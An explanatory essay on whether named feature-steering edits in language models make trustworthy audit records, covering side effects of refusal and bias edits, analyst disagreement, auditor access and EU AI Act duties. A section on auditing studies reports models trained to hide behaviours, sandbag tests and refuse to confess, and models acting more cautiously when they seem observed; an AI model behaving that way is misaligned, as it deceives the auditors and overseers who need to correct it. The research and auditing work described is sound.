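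The overlap can also be strongly negative. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that features 14004 and 3517 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B have a cosine similarity of −0.82. Subtracting 10 units of the first feature therefore moves the activation 8.2 units along the second. An engineer could log this edit as turning the first feature down or the second up, and either entry would be largely true.

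Mayne and colleagues found this pair while trying to describe an existing steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in terms of features. When they passed the vector through the encoder, the result suggested it pushed towards feature 3517. They think it more natural to say it pushed away from feature 14004, which the encoder can't express because it never produces negative values. Four of the five features the encoder ranked highest for this vector were also in the top five for a vector of zeros. An auditor who receives an unlabelled edit therefore can't just run it through the encoder and read off the feature names.

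The approximation holds only for small edits. Large edits can also weaken information the model needs for its task, because models like these rescale the activation before each layer uses it. If an edit adds a vector that is as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, the rescaling shrinks everything in the original by about 30%.

### More refusals and worse arithmetic

The refusal feature in J. Smith's log entry comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who found it by looking at which features were active while Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then fixed each candidate at a high value and counted refusals, so the name "refusal" is based on an effect they tested.

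They measured refusals with WildGuard, a set of harmful and safe requests, many of them worded to trick the model. They measured general ability with MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school maths problems. For comparison, they tried a system prompt that told the model to think about safety before answering.

| | No edit | System prompt | Fixed at 10 | Fixed at 12 |
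|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU correct | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K correct | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The label correctly described the intended effect. With the feature fixed at 12, though, the model also refused two thirds of the safe requests and solved fewer than half as many maths problems. A careful reader of the log might have guessed the first side effect, but not the second. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on these tests. The model gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, it picked option C much more often than any other.

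A repeat of the experiment with a feature for Western philosophy tested whether safety features are a special case. Accuracy fell by as much or more, and at one point the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Editing refusal in Llama 3.1 8B had a similar but milder effect, raising refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80% while lowering accuracy on MMLU from 68% to 59%.

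The intended effect varied by topic. O'Brien and colleagues also simulated attackers who work towards a harmful request over several turns. Fixing the feature at 10 lowered the attackers' average success rate from 56% to 43%, but on one of the five topics the rate rose from 24% to 28%. Other researchers have found that edits made for harmless purposes can weaken a model's refusals.

These results come from a fairly small dictionary, and O'Brien and colleagues think a larger one might offer more precise features. They also suggest applying the edit only when a separate classifier flags a request, which would leave most maths problems unaffected. Both ideas are sensible, but the system prompt barely reduced accuracy and held the multi-turn attacks to a 29% success rate, slightly better than the stronger edit's 33%. However, it raised refusals of harmful single requests much less than the edits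 did.

### Bias features that change other opinions

Engineers can avoid much of the general damage by using lower strengths. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU held up well at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond them. Even within this range, some edits changed the model's answers on subjects that the features' labels didn't mention.

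Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. Someone who tested the edit only on gender, as the label suggests, would have missed the larger effect. They might also have expected an "awareness" feature to reduce gender bias. Anthropic suggests that gender bias may have risen because the model started to overemphasise gender, and notes that a label describes a feature's topic but not the direction of its effect.

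As expected, editing a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, while editing a feature about immigration changed that share by only about 4 points. If the abortion edit had changed a chatbot's answers on immigration, an auditor looking for the cause would probably check the log entry for the immigration feature first.

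Some broad effects are welcome. Turning up a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories that Anthropic tested, including a 17% drop for age, without making the answers less accurate.

The experiment covered 29 features out of millions. It used multiple-choice questions with only ten sampled answers each, so the smaller differences may be noise. In a limited comparison, Anthropic also found that prompts had about as many unintended effects on these political questions as feature edits did. This is a fair defence of feature editing as a technique, but it gives less support to the argument about records, because few people would accept the text of a prompt as proof of what the prompt does.

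### Forecasting side effects before an edit

A defender of named records could reply that engineers should screen features for side effects before using them. Duan tested how well such screening works with 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each edit added a feature at strength 1 to the last token of Wikipedia passages.

The first measure, stability, describes whether an edit changes the output in the same way in different passages. Let Δᵢ be the list of changes in the model's scores for every possible next token in passage i, and let Δ̄ be the average of these lists. Stability is then

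S = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

The stability measure is 1 if the changes all lie along one line and close to 0 if they have little in common. Because the measure takes absolute values, an edit that makes a word more likely in one passage and less likely in another can still count as stable. Duan therefore reports a second version that keeps the sign.

The other measure, collateral spread, counts how many features in a later layer change by more than 0.05. Duan divides this count by the size of the change in the output, so that an edit doesn't score badly merely because it changes the output a lot.

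Duan then tried to forecast both measures from facts available before any edit, such as crowding (how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours), how often the feature is active and with which others, and how strongly its direction affects next-token scores. The forecasts had rank correlations with the measured results of 0.40 to 0.59 for signed stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the collateral count. The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 it was crowding. For collateral in Pythia and Llama it was the direct effect on next-token scores. In Gemma it was the size of the feature's encoder weights, which was associated with stability.

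As a practical test, Duan took features that hadn't been used to fit the forecasts and compared those with the best forecasts ("clean") with those with the worst ("messy") on new passages:

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
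| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The clean features were significantly better on both measures only in GPT-2, and the collateral result there isn't significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia they were significantly better only on stability, and in Gemma and Llama only on collateral. Each group had only 25 to 32 features.

In Llama, the clean features had 26% less collateral for the same amount of effect, which is a useful result. But stability was low for both groups in the two larger models. Even the features with good forecasts changed the output quite differently from one passage to the next, which is a problem for a label that describes a single effect. Duan used the same strength in all four models, so a stronger edit might give different results.

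A company would also have to revalidate its screen whenever it changed the dictionary. When Duan replaced Llama's dictionary with one four times as large, the forecasts still worked, but the benefit of screening became less reliable and appeared in stability instead of collateral.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the lowest strength at which steering a feature raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with close neighbours in the dictionary generally needed less strength. The rank correlation between this crowding and the strength needed reached −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B, but only −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict which of the working features needed less strength.

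The first-order equation suggests why crowding would matter. If a neighbouring feature's direction has an overlap of 0.4 with the edited feature's, adding 5 units of the edited feature also adds about 2 units of the neighbour. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the general refusal direction as the neighbours of other features. A feature may therefore seem responsive because the edit also changes related features that don't appear in the log.

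This could make features harder to choose. Crowded features tended to need less steering strength in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but they also tended to have more side effects in Duan's results for GPT-2. An engineer who prefers features that need less strength may be choosing the ones whose effects spread furthest, although the weaker edit would offset some of this. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, and they call this the most important open question for turning their method into safety guidance.

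Screening is a reasonable way to choose between candidate features, and it takes much less work than testing them all. It supports premise 4 much less strongly, because a forecast of collateral estimates how broad the side effects are without identifying them. Duan's count includes any later feature that changes, even those that carry out the intended change, and an edit with a low count could still disable the one ability a hospital depends on. J. Smith could not have learned from a good collateral score whether Phi-3 Mini could still do arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues found that out by giving the edited model maths problems.

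## Whether a second examiner would reach the same finding

O'Brien and colleagues could test their edit because they had the model and the dictionary. Premise 5 requires that an outsider can do the same. The outsider's findings should also agree with the developer's. A record gives little assurance if a second competent person, with the same model and tools, would have written a different one.

### One behaviour analysed 15,840 ways

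*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement for circuits, which are a different kind of evidence from named features. A circuit is a set of connections inside a model that supposedly carries out one behaviour. The paper studied GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 such connections, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

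An analyst finds a circuit by estimating how much worse the answer would be if each connection's activity were replaced, then keeping the connections that matter most. The analyst has to choose what to replace the activity with, how to measure the effect and where to set the cut-off, among other things. Mahale took options for seven of these choices from published work and planned 18,480 combinations. One of the seven methods for finding circuits crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit passed the cut-off, so 7,561 produced a result.

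A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Each statement gave the layers most responsible for the behaviour (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale didn't use a language model to write the statements, because its inconsistency would have been impossible to separate from the circuits'.

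The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the settings, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers was responsible. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it was a sparse circuit in the late layers. A company could have filed either statement and cited published methods for every step.

### The flip rate and the filing rule

Mahale's flip rate is the chance that two settings picked at random lead to different statements:

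F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of settings that produced a statement, n is the number that produced a given statement, and the sum runs over the different statements. Suppose ten analysts examine a model, and six report "early layers" while four report "late layers". They form 45 pairs, of which 6 × 4 = 24 disagree, so the flip rate is 53%. The flip rate for Mahale's circuits was 73.2%, and with nine different statements it could not have been much higher than 89%.

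Mahale also proposes a rule for when such evidence is stable enough to file. Let π* be the share of settings that give the commonest statement, and let α be the share of disagreement that a regulator will tolerate. The company may file the statement only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

A regulator who tolerated 20% disagreement would need 80% of settings to agree, and here only 41.1% did. To apply the rule, a company lists the settings a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns results into statements. It then reports the rate of agreement and how many settings gave no result. The rule is practical because the regulator never has to decide which setting is correct.

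The rule has a loophole, because vaguer statements are easier to agree on. A company whose only possible statement was "several layers contribute" would score 100%. Vagueness wasn't enough for the filing in this study to pass, since even a statement with just two possible versions reached only 72.9%. Still, a regulator would probably need to approve the wording in advance. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, because all the published methods could share a flaw.

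Much of the 73.2% comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Mahale's counts imply that all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections gave the most common statement, while only about 9% of the smaller ones did. A sensible analyst might refuse to report a circuit that contains almost a third of the model. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, so more than a quarter of pairs still differed on which part of the model was responsible. Fixing the measure of damage, the most influential single choice, lowered the original rate only to 59.4%.

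Different circuits could still do the same job, so Mahale compared which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, which was hardly better than chance given how often each was right (0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The circuits did carry some information, because at equal sizes they disagreed less often than random sets of connections did (27% against 42%).

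### From circuits to named features

The 73.2% figure does not carry over to feature edits. It describes one task in one very small model from 2019, and Mahale makes no claim about larger ones. Mahale planned a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. A record of a feature edit also fixes many of the choices that Mahale varied. Once a company has stored the vector, layer and strength, a second engineer can make exactly the same edit.

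However, the method carries over well to feature labels. A developer who labels a feature also makes several defensible choices, including which dictionary and explainer to use and which passages to show the explainer. Even retraining the dictionary with a new random seed can replace many of its features. An auditor could repeat the labelling under 50 combinations of these choices and count how often the label "refusal" came back. It would be hard to decide when two labels mean the same thing, because free text needs a judge and Mahale's rule forbids using a language model as one. A structured notation for labels, as in *Semantic Regexes*, would help.

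Behavioural tests should be easier to repeat than labels. Anyone who runs Chojnacki's 64 histories on the same model with the same edit should get nearly the same probabilities. But the set-up also matters, since Fan and colleagues' unsteered model took more risks when they changed how they ran it.

Competent analysts also disagree in fields other than research on AI models. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites a study in which 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration policy and produced widely varying estimates. In the paper's own experiment, AI agents did the same job on three datasets, and separate runs often reached opposite verdicts on whether the data supported a hypothesis. Replacing human auditors with AI agents would therefore make second opinions much cheaper, but it would not ensure that they agree.

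### Two accounts of one small network

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two peer-reviewed studies contradicted each other. Both studied networks with a single hidden layer that learn to combine rearrangements. For example, given two ways of shuffling five objects, the network has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, and mathematicians understand the task completely.

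Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case with single numbers. It instead described the network as counting how many sets of a certain kind, called cosets, contain both the combined shuffle and a candidate answer.

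Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found a structure that both studies had missed. The matrices do play a part, by rearranging a small fixed set of vectors the network has learned. Lan and colleagues describe the earlier explanations as each partly correct, but impossible to compare because of how the researchers had run their experiments.

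Wu and colleagues also found a way to test an explanation without trusting its author. Their program uses the network and the explanation to calculate a minimum accuracy for the network. This minimum is valid even if the explanation is false, because a bad explanation only lowers it. For 45% of the networks trained on shuffles of five objects, they used their own explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy, in a third of the time it takes to try every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

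An auditor would want something like this for a feature edit, but it would be much harder to build because no formula defines the correct response to every request a chatbot might receive. It took three teams to sort out a network with 14,400 inputs, so one team's account of a feature in a production model deserves some caution.

### When repeating a result is not enough

Lan and colleagues want researchers to share replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a common platform, and to turn what they learn into guidelines for auditors. Several of the checks they list apply directly to named features:

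- Look for examples of the concept where the feature is inactive, and intervene to find out whether absorption is the cause.
- Train several dictionaries and see whether the feature comes back.
- Run the same labelling procedure on a model with random weights. Automatic labelling can produce sensible-looking labels even there, so a good label alone is weak evidence that the model has learned a concept.
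- Test a steering edit on varied benchmarks, because it may work less well on unfamiliar inputs.

They also work through an invented audit of a medical model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. In the example, researchers say they have found the components responsible. The auditors obtain the exact model and code, check the test data and repeat the main experiment with new random seeds. The auditors get similar results, but the claim still fails because the researchers used a bad measure.

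The researchers had looked only at the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose a model gives "urgent" 10%, "non-urgent" 20% and all other words 70%, and after the experiment these become 25%, 50% and 25%. The probability of "urgent" has more than doubled, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely, so the model's diagnosis hasn't changed. When the auditors compared the scores for the two words directly, several of the supposedly important components had no effect or the opposite effect.

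A second examiner who follows the developer's instructions exactly can therefore reach the same wrong conclusion. An examiner checking a refusal edit would make the equivalent mistake by counting refusals of harmful requests, finding the promised increase and never testing whether the model also refuses safe requests. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They had not yet recruited users for the platform, so nobody knows whether researchers would do this checking for little credit.

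### What an outsider needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what an auditor can see and do. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the weights and activations and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding material such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. To check a named edit thoroughly, an outsider would need some of each:

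| Question | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Does the edit have the claimed effect? | The model with and without the edit, and a free choice of test inputs |
| Does the running edit match the record? | The weights, or hosted access to them, and the stored vector or encoder |
| Does the label fit what activates the feature? | The encoder, the passages behind the label, and new text |
| Do other features do the same job? | The whole dictionary |
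| How did the developer choose this feature? | A list of the features and strengths that the developer tried |

The first question needs the least access, but an ordinary customer account would still not be enough, because customers see only the edited chatbot and have no unsteered version to compare it with. For the fourth question, a public dictionary may be incomplete, as Goodfire's is.

A company can allow most of this without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the company's systems but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison, this permits the same attacks, interpretability work and retraining as full white-box access. They also discuss secure research sites and legal agreements, which other industries already use for audits.

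Documents and computer access may not be enough either. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, responds that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none. For a feature edit, the most useful person might be the engineer who remembers which 40 features didn't work.

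But auditors who sit beside a company's staff may find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, called the proposal "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic could also redact proprietary information from the auditors' reports, though it could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. A company could easily regard its dictionary and the evidence behind its labels as proprietary, and a reader could not repeat the auditor's work without them.

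### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a method of explanation can be useful when an engineer is debugging a model and worthless when a company is defending its product before a regulator. The engineer wants the true label for a feature, but the company may prefer whichever defensible label sounds best.

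Some programs explain single decisions, such as a refused loan, by stating how much each fact about the applicant counted. In one study, four of these programs gave markedly different explanations for the same prediction by the same model. Another approach looks for changes to the application that would have reversed the decision. In the same study, it produced more than 100 possible explanations for each person in a standard set of credit data, so a bank could truthfully give the one least likely to cause trouble. The study also found that, on a breast cancer dataset, explanations of an accurate classifier were hard to tell apart from explanations of one trained on random answers.

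Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the supplied explanations and test the decisions directly. The examiner has to query the system anyway to check whether an explanation matches it, and can use those queries to look for discrimination. They leave open how many legal questions an examiner could settle with queries alone.

Bordt and colleagues think no single correct explanation exists for the kind of decision they consider, but it would be too pessimistic to say the same of every feature. Their examples were tables of data about people, and feature labels can be tested more rigorously. A label implies predictions about which text activates the feature and what happens when someone edits the feature, and these predictions can turn out to be wrong.

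A developer can describe the same edit in more than one way. When two features point in nearly opposite directions, it can choose which one to name. It could also try several dictionaries and explainers and file the most reassuring label. An outsider who received only that label couldn't tell whether this had happened, which is a good reason for auditors to write their own labels and ask for the ones the developer rejected.

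### Searching for planted behaviour

The best argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals comes from experiments in which one team hides a problem and another looks for it. In Marks and colleagues (2025), the hidden problem was an objective related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. None of the four teams knew beforehand what they were looking for, but three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had access to the model's internals, but they also had the training data, so the result can't be credited to features alone.

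Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test that researchers could repeat, which is difficult with human teams because they can't forget the answer. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

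| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatic prompts for raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Many automatic prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Many automatic prompts that supply the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| Steering towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped a great deal with one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. When the agent could only chat with the model, it found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. When it could also see the labels of active features, it noticed several about regulation and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. Some other tools did even better on this model, with up to 15 successes.

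For a model that cheated on programming tests, the labels pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have used the clue. The agent was Haiku, a small model by current standards, so the low score for autoencoders may partly reflect its limitations. The hidden behaviours came from narrow retraining, which could make them easier to find than problems that arise during ordinary development.

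The honesty result shows how an edit's name can mislead an auditor. The researchers made the steering vector from the difference between honest and dishonest responses, so its name had a better basis than most feature labels. But the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. An auditor who trusted the label "honesty, increased" would have believed these false confessions.

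*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests, as an AI system might to hide a dangerous ability. The blue team had 160 hours of work to find those two, and it judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two and wrongly flagged all three normal models. After another 80 hours, with permission to retrain the models, it judged two of the five correctly.

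The blue team didn't use sparse autoencoders during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried Goodfire's dictionary afterwards, when they already knew which two models were hiding something. Some of the most active features in those two models were labelled as programming errors, hedging and refusal, which looked suspicious. But on the same tests, the top feature in the ordinary Llama model was labelled as the assistant explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request. That model wasn't hiding anything and hadn't refused, so an auditor who relied on the label could have flagged it too. Taylor and colleagues still disagree about whether the features would have helped.

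### Behavioural tests and hidden objectives

If internal tools perform this unevenly, an auditor might prefer to test only behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't support some of the claims governments now want companies to make, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test gives the same answers as a model without one, so an auditor can't tell them apart however many answers they collect. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability.

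*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum that any audit should include, because they provide concrete evidence about the actual system. Its further claim that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice now seems too confident. Krywko reports that when the research group Transluce varied the user's identity, leading models adapted to it. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious for people who seemed to work at AI labs, as an auditor easily could.

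Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a company backs a specific claim, such as reliable refusal of requests about biological weapons, with internal evidence as well as refusal rates. The company would supply a linear probe that detects such requests, an experiment identifying the components that refusal depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the pass marks in advance. A verifier would repeat everything on protected hardware and publish the result, pass or fail. Seth and Sankarapu think much of this is feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest.

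This plan addresses several of Bordt and colleagues' complaints, since the company doesn't set the pass marks and a second examiner repeats the work. It also doesn't rely on autoencoder labels. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap alone, and that a probe could pass every test without capturing what makes the model safe. Their earlier paper, *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), proposed permanent logs that trace decisions to parts of a model, for use by auditors and insurers. It also warned about "explanation theater", meaning persuasive stories that fail under scrutiny.

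Internal evidence also can't easily prove that something is absent. Finding no feature for deception in a model is some evidence that deception is absent, but the dictionary may lack such a feature, or another feature may have absorbed it. Internal and behavioural tests fail for different reasons, though, so an auditor who uses both is more likely to catch a problem.

### Clues and proof

Auditors can use a feature label as a clue even if many labels are wrong. In the case of the model biased against AI regulation, the agent used the labels only to choose what to ask about, and the model's answers revealed the bias. A misleading label would have led the agent to waste a few questions. A second examiner could confirm the result by asking the model about AI regulation, without finding the same features or using the same dictionary.

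When a developer offers a label as proof, nobody has to ask follow-up questions, so an error in the label becomes an error in the conclusion. The developer also chooses which label to offer. If J. Smith's employer wants to convince a hospital that its refusal edit is safe, an auditor could give the edited and unedited models the same harmful requests, safe requests and maths problems. The auditor would find the drop in maths scores regardless of what the company had called feature 22373.

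## What rules require and what developers disclose

To offer the label as proof, J. Smith's employer could put the entry for feature 22373 in a file for a regulator, instructions for the hospital, a letter to a patient or a report on its website. These readers have different legal rights, and most are entitled to more information than the entry contains.

### The EU's rules and their dates

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, lending and medical devices. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore moved the start to 2 December 2027 for hiring, lending and other uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices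 and other products with their own safety laws.

The Act doesn't mention sparse autoencoders or feature edits, so the last two columns of this table are interpretations that no court has tested.

| Provision | Applies from | Does it cover a feature edit? | Is a label enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, as a design choice or a later change | No |
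| Logs (Article 12) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably, if the edit could affect risk | No, and the log may not need one |
| Instructions for users (Article 13) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, through its effect on performance | No |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if supervisors see or adjust features | Only if it leads them to correct conclusions |
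| New assessment after a substantial modification | In practice, with the duties above | Sometimes | No |
| Explanations to affected people (Article 86) | August 2026 | Only indirectly | No |
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | August 2025 | Yes, if the model's developer makes the edit | No |

### Documentation and logs

Article 11 requires a company to write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system and to keep that documentation up to date (Springlex, *Article 11 Technical documentation*). An engineer who edits an internal feature in a system already on sale could immediately make the documentation inaccurate. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, but their documentation must still let the authorities judge whether the system complies.

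Suppose the hospital's chatbot counts as a medical device and its maker fixes the refusal feature at 12. The list of required contents in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* covers the edit in several places:

- **Changes during the system's life.** The one-line log entry would do most of this job.
- **Design choices, with their rationale and assumptions.** The label is useful here, as part of the engineer's reasons.
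- **Tools from other companies.** If the dictionary came from outside, the file has to describe how the maker used it.
- **Foreseeable unintended outcomes.** O'Brien and colleagues' findings on safe requests and maths problems belong here.
- **Test reports.** The people responsible must date and sign them, and the company must explain why its measures are appropriate.

Annex IV also requires a description of the system's "general logic", where a company might be tempted to list named features. Basing that list on a single analysis would be risky, because Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2% for statements based on circuits.

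Logs can help establish which version of the chatbot answered a particular patient, which the technical documentation can't do because an engineer can switch a feature edit on and off between requests. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks or a possible substantial modification. A change in a feature's strength would plausibly count. The Article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, including the start and end of each use, so a chatbot's maker has to decide what to log. The feature's number, its value and the time would be more useful than the feature's label.

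### What the hospital and its staff receive

The Act calls the hospital a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the maker to give deployers instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". "Refusal, increased" is concise and clear, and the tests on Phi-3 Mini showed it was correct. It is far from complete, because the instructions must also give the accuracy the hospital can expect. If the hospital uses the chatbot for calculations, the instructions should reflect the drop in its maths scores, though they could do so without mentioning the edit.

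The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who supervise the system be able to interpret its output correctly, and suggests taking into account the interpretation tools available. A screen showing the names of active features could be one of these tools. But its maker would have to test it on the staff who will use it, because some of the labels that Yan and colleagues tested misled volunteers. Supervisors must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces, and a reassuring label could easily encourage this bias.

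Some developers might offer supervisors a "refusal" slider as a means of control. Article 14 describes a stop button or similar procedure that must halt the system in a safe state. The slider would not replace it, because a chatbot with refusal turned up still answers questions.

### When an edit requires a new assessment

A company that has assessed a high-risk system must assess it again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. It excludes changes in systems that continue to learn after sale, as long as the company determined and assessed those changes in advance.

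Feature edits are harder to classify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy report on this problem, uses a modified system for HR and evaluation as one of its cases. In an invented example of the same kind, an engineer adjusts a program that ranks job applicants, turning down a feature labelled "career breaks" to make the ranking fairer to parents. The program's purpose stays the same and the label suggests a small improvement, but the edit might make the ranking less accurate for older applicants, which could affect compliance. When Anthropic turned up a gender feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's age bias rose by more than its gender bias. The company has to measure such side effects because the label doesn't reveal them.

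A company could try to avoid repeated assessments by declaring a range in advance, such as any value of the refusal feature between 10 and 12. That would be reasonable only if the company tested the whole range, because Phi-3 Mini's side effects were much worse at 12 than at 10.

The new dates also give some companies a reason to make edits sound minor. If a high-risk system is on the market before its duties start, the European Parliament and Council exempt it until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies usually label their own edits, and one with an exempt system would rather record "small adjustment to tone" than "changed when the model refuses".

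If the hospital edits the system itself and the edit amounts to a substantial modification, the hospital can take on the legal duties of a provider. The original maker then has to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing on what information and access they will provide. People who publish free open-source tools are exempt, and the exemption probably covers many public dictionaries. A company that bases an edit on one of these dictionaries can't count on its publisher to explain a doubtful label.

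### Explaining a decision to the person affected

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. For example, it covers someone refused a loan after an AI system scored the application. The deployer, in this case the bank, must give the explanation, but it may not know about an edit made by its supplier. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

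A record of an edit is poorly suited to explaining a decision to the person it affects. If an engineer weakened a feature labelled "financial distress", the change applied to every applicant. An applicant who was refused needs to know which facts about her counted against her and whether any of them were wrong. For this reason, Mahale wrote separate statements for affected people, which begin with the part of the input that mattered instead of the layers responsible. The edit may still have decided the outcome, but the bank would have to run her application again on the unsteered model to find out.

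artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when this right took effect. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear how much anyone can do with the right before then.

### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European Commission (2026) says most of the Act's rules and enforcement powers start to apply on 2 August 2026.

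These developers must document how they trained and tested a model. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible systemic risk, the documentation must also cover adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. A permanent feature edit would count as such an adaptation. Developers must give the documentation to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it.

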